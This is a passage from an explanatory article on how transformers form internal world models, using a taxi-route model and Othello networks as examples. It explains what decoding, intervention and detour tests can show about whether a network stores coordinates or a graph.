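Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They kept the intersections in their real places and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had many streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over others. Routes from the true map, with random errors added at the same rate, produced a much better map, so occasional random errors couldn't explain the model's result.

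The same tests revealed a difference between two Othello networks that had looked alike when probed. The network trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games failed to group most openings that led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves.

### Losing one's place on a good map

According to *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), the random-walk model had a good internal street map but got lost because it tracked its position on the map incorrectly.

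Researchers found a direction in the model's activations for almost every intersection. To test the streets, they inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%. They also shifted the taxi's encoded position to an intersection beside its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model then made the turn that would reach the destination from the new position at least once, which is a lenient standard.

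The trouble is that the model crowds thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations. The direction for one is on average only about 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's, so a strong signal for one intersection also registers as a signal about two thirds as strong for another (the cosine of 48 degrees is 0.67). When the true signal weakens and noise builds up, the signal for the wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the model may then make a turn that is legal only there. Many of these errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

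Forced detours send the taxi on long, unlikely routes that leave it far from its destination, where the true signal is weakest. Removing the noise from the position code cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The model located both taxis at the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. The test is strict. It accepts a turn only if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, such as 1%, so a turn at 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a disagreement. Longer continuations give the model more chances to make an error. When the researchers lengthened them, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the model still located the starting points correctly.

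*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) restricted the taxi tests to journeys that required planning no further ahead than the training data did, so that planning failures wouldn't be mistaken for faults in the map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training models to predict several turns ahead improved their compression and made them more resistant to detours.

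The incoherent drawing was poor evidence about what the random-walk model stored, but it was good evidence that the model would sometimes drive through walls. The detour test correctly identified the conditions in which it did. A faithful map in this model does not show that the models trained on shortest paths also had one, and those models did much worse on every test of consistency.

The street test suggests that the model's map is a graph, because it shows that an intersection plus a turn leads to the next intersection. But Beckmann and colleagues also found a "goal compass", a ring-shaped code for the direction from the taxi to its destination. Rotating this code made the taxi head in the chosen direction, and deleting it left the taxi's turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach. A graph without distances or directions couldn't supply the direction to the destination.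 The model might calculate it from coordinates, or it might have learned roughly which way to head from each area to each other area.

### What each test can establish

| Test | Content | Use | Format | Coordinate code or graph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Success shows that the information is present. Failure may mean that the probe asked for the wrong variables. | No evidence | Shows only that a certain calculation can extract the information | Hardly, because both can yield a good map |
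| Baseline comparison | Shows how much of the information came from training | No evidence | Little evidence | A little, if the researcher leaves whole regions out of the fitting |
| Intervention | Success confirms what the edited activations stand for | Success is strong evidence. Failure is weak evidence against use. | Good evidence, if different formats predict different effects | Yes, with a suitable edit |
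| Detour or consistency test | Shows whether behaviour fits a single layout | Shows whether the network applies the information reliably, but not how | Little evidence | Sometimes, since distances that no plan could contain suggest a graph |

A suitable edit changes one place and checks the answers about others, much as Qin and colleagues did when they spliced family relationships. Add a town D to the other three, 1 km east of C, and suppose that a network has learned the chain from A to B to C to D. A researcher edits its activations so that it places C 8 km north of B instead of 4 km, then asks for two distances:

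| Distance | Before the edit | After the edit, coordinate code | After the edit, graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 5.7 km | 5.7 km | 8.9 km |
| C to D | 1 km | 4.1 km | 1 km |

An edit that moves C leaves D where it was if the network uses a coordinate code, but moves D too if it uses a graph, because D is still 1 km east of C. The researcher would need to try the edit at several layers, because a network could start with links and add them up into coordinates later, as the GPT-2 model trained on random walks seems to do. An edit made before that point would move D even in a network that ends up with coordinates.
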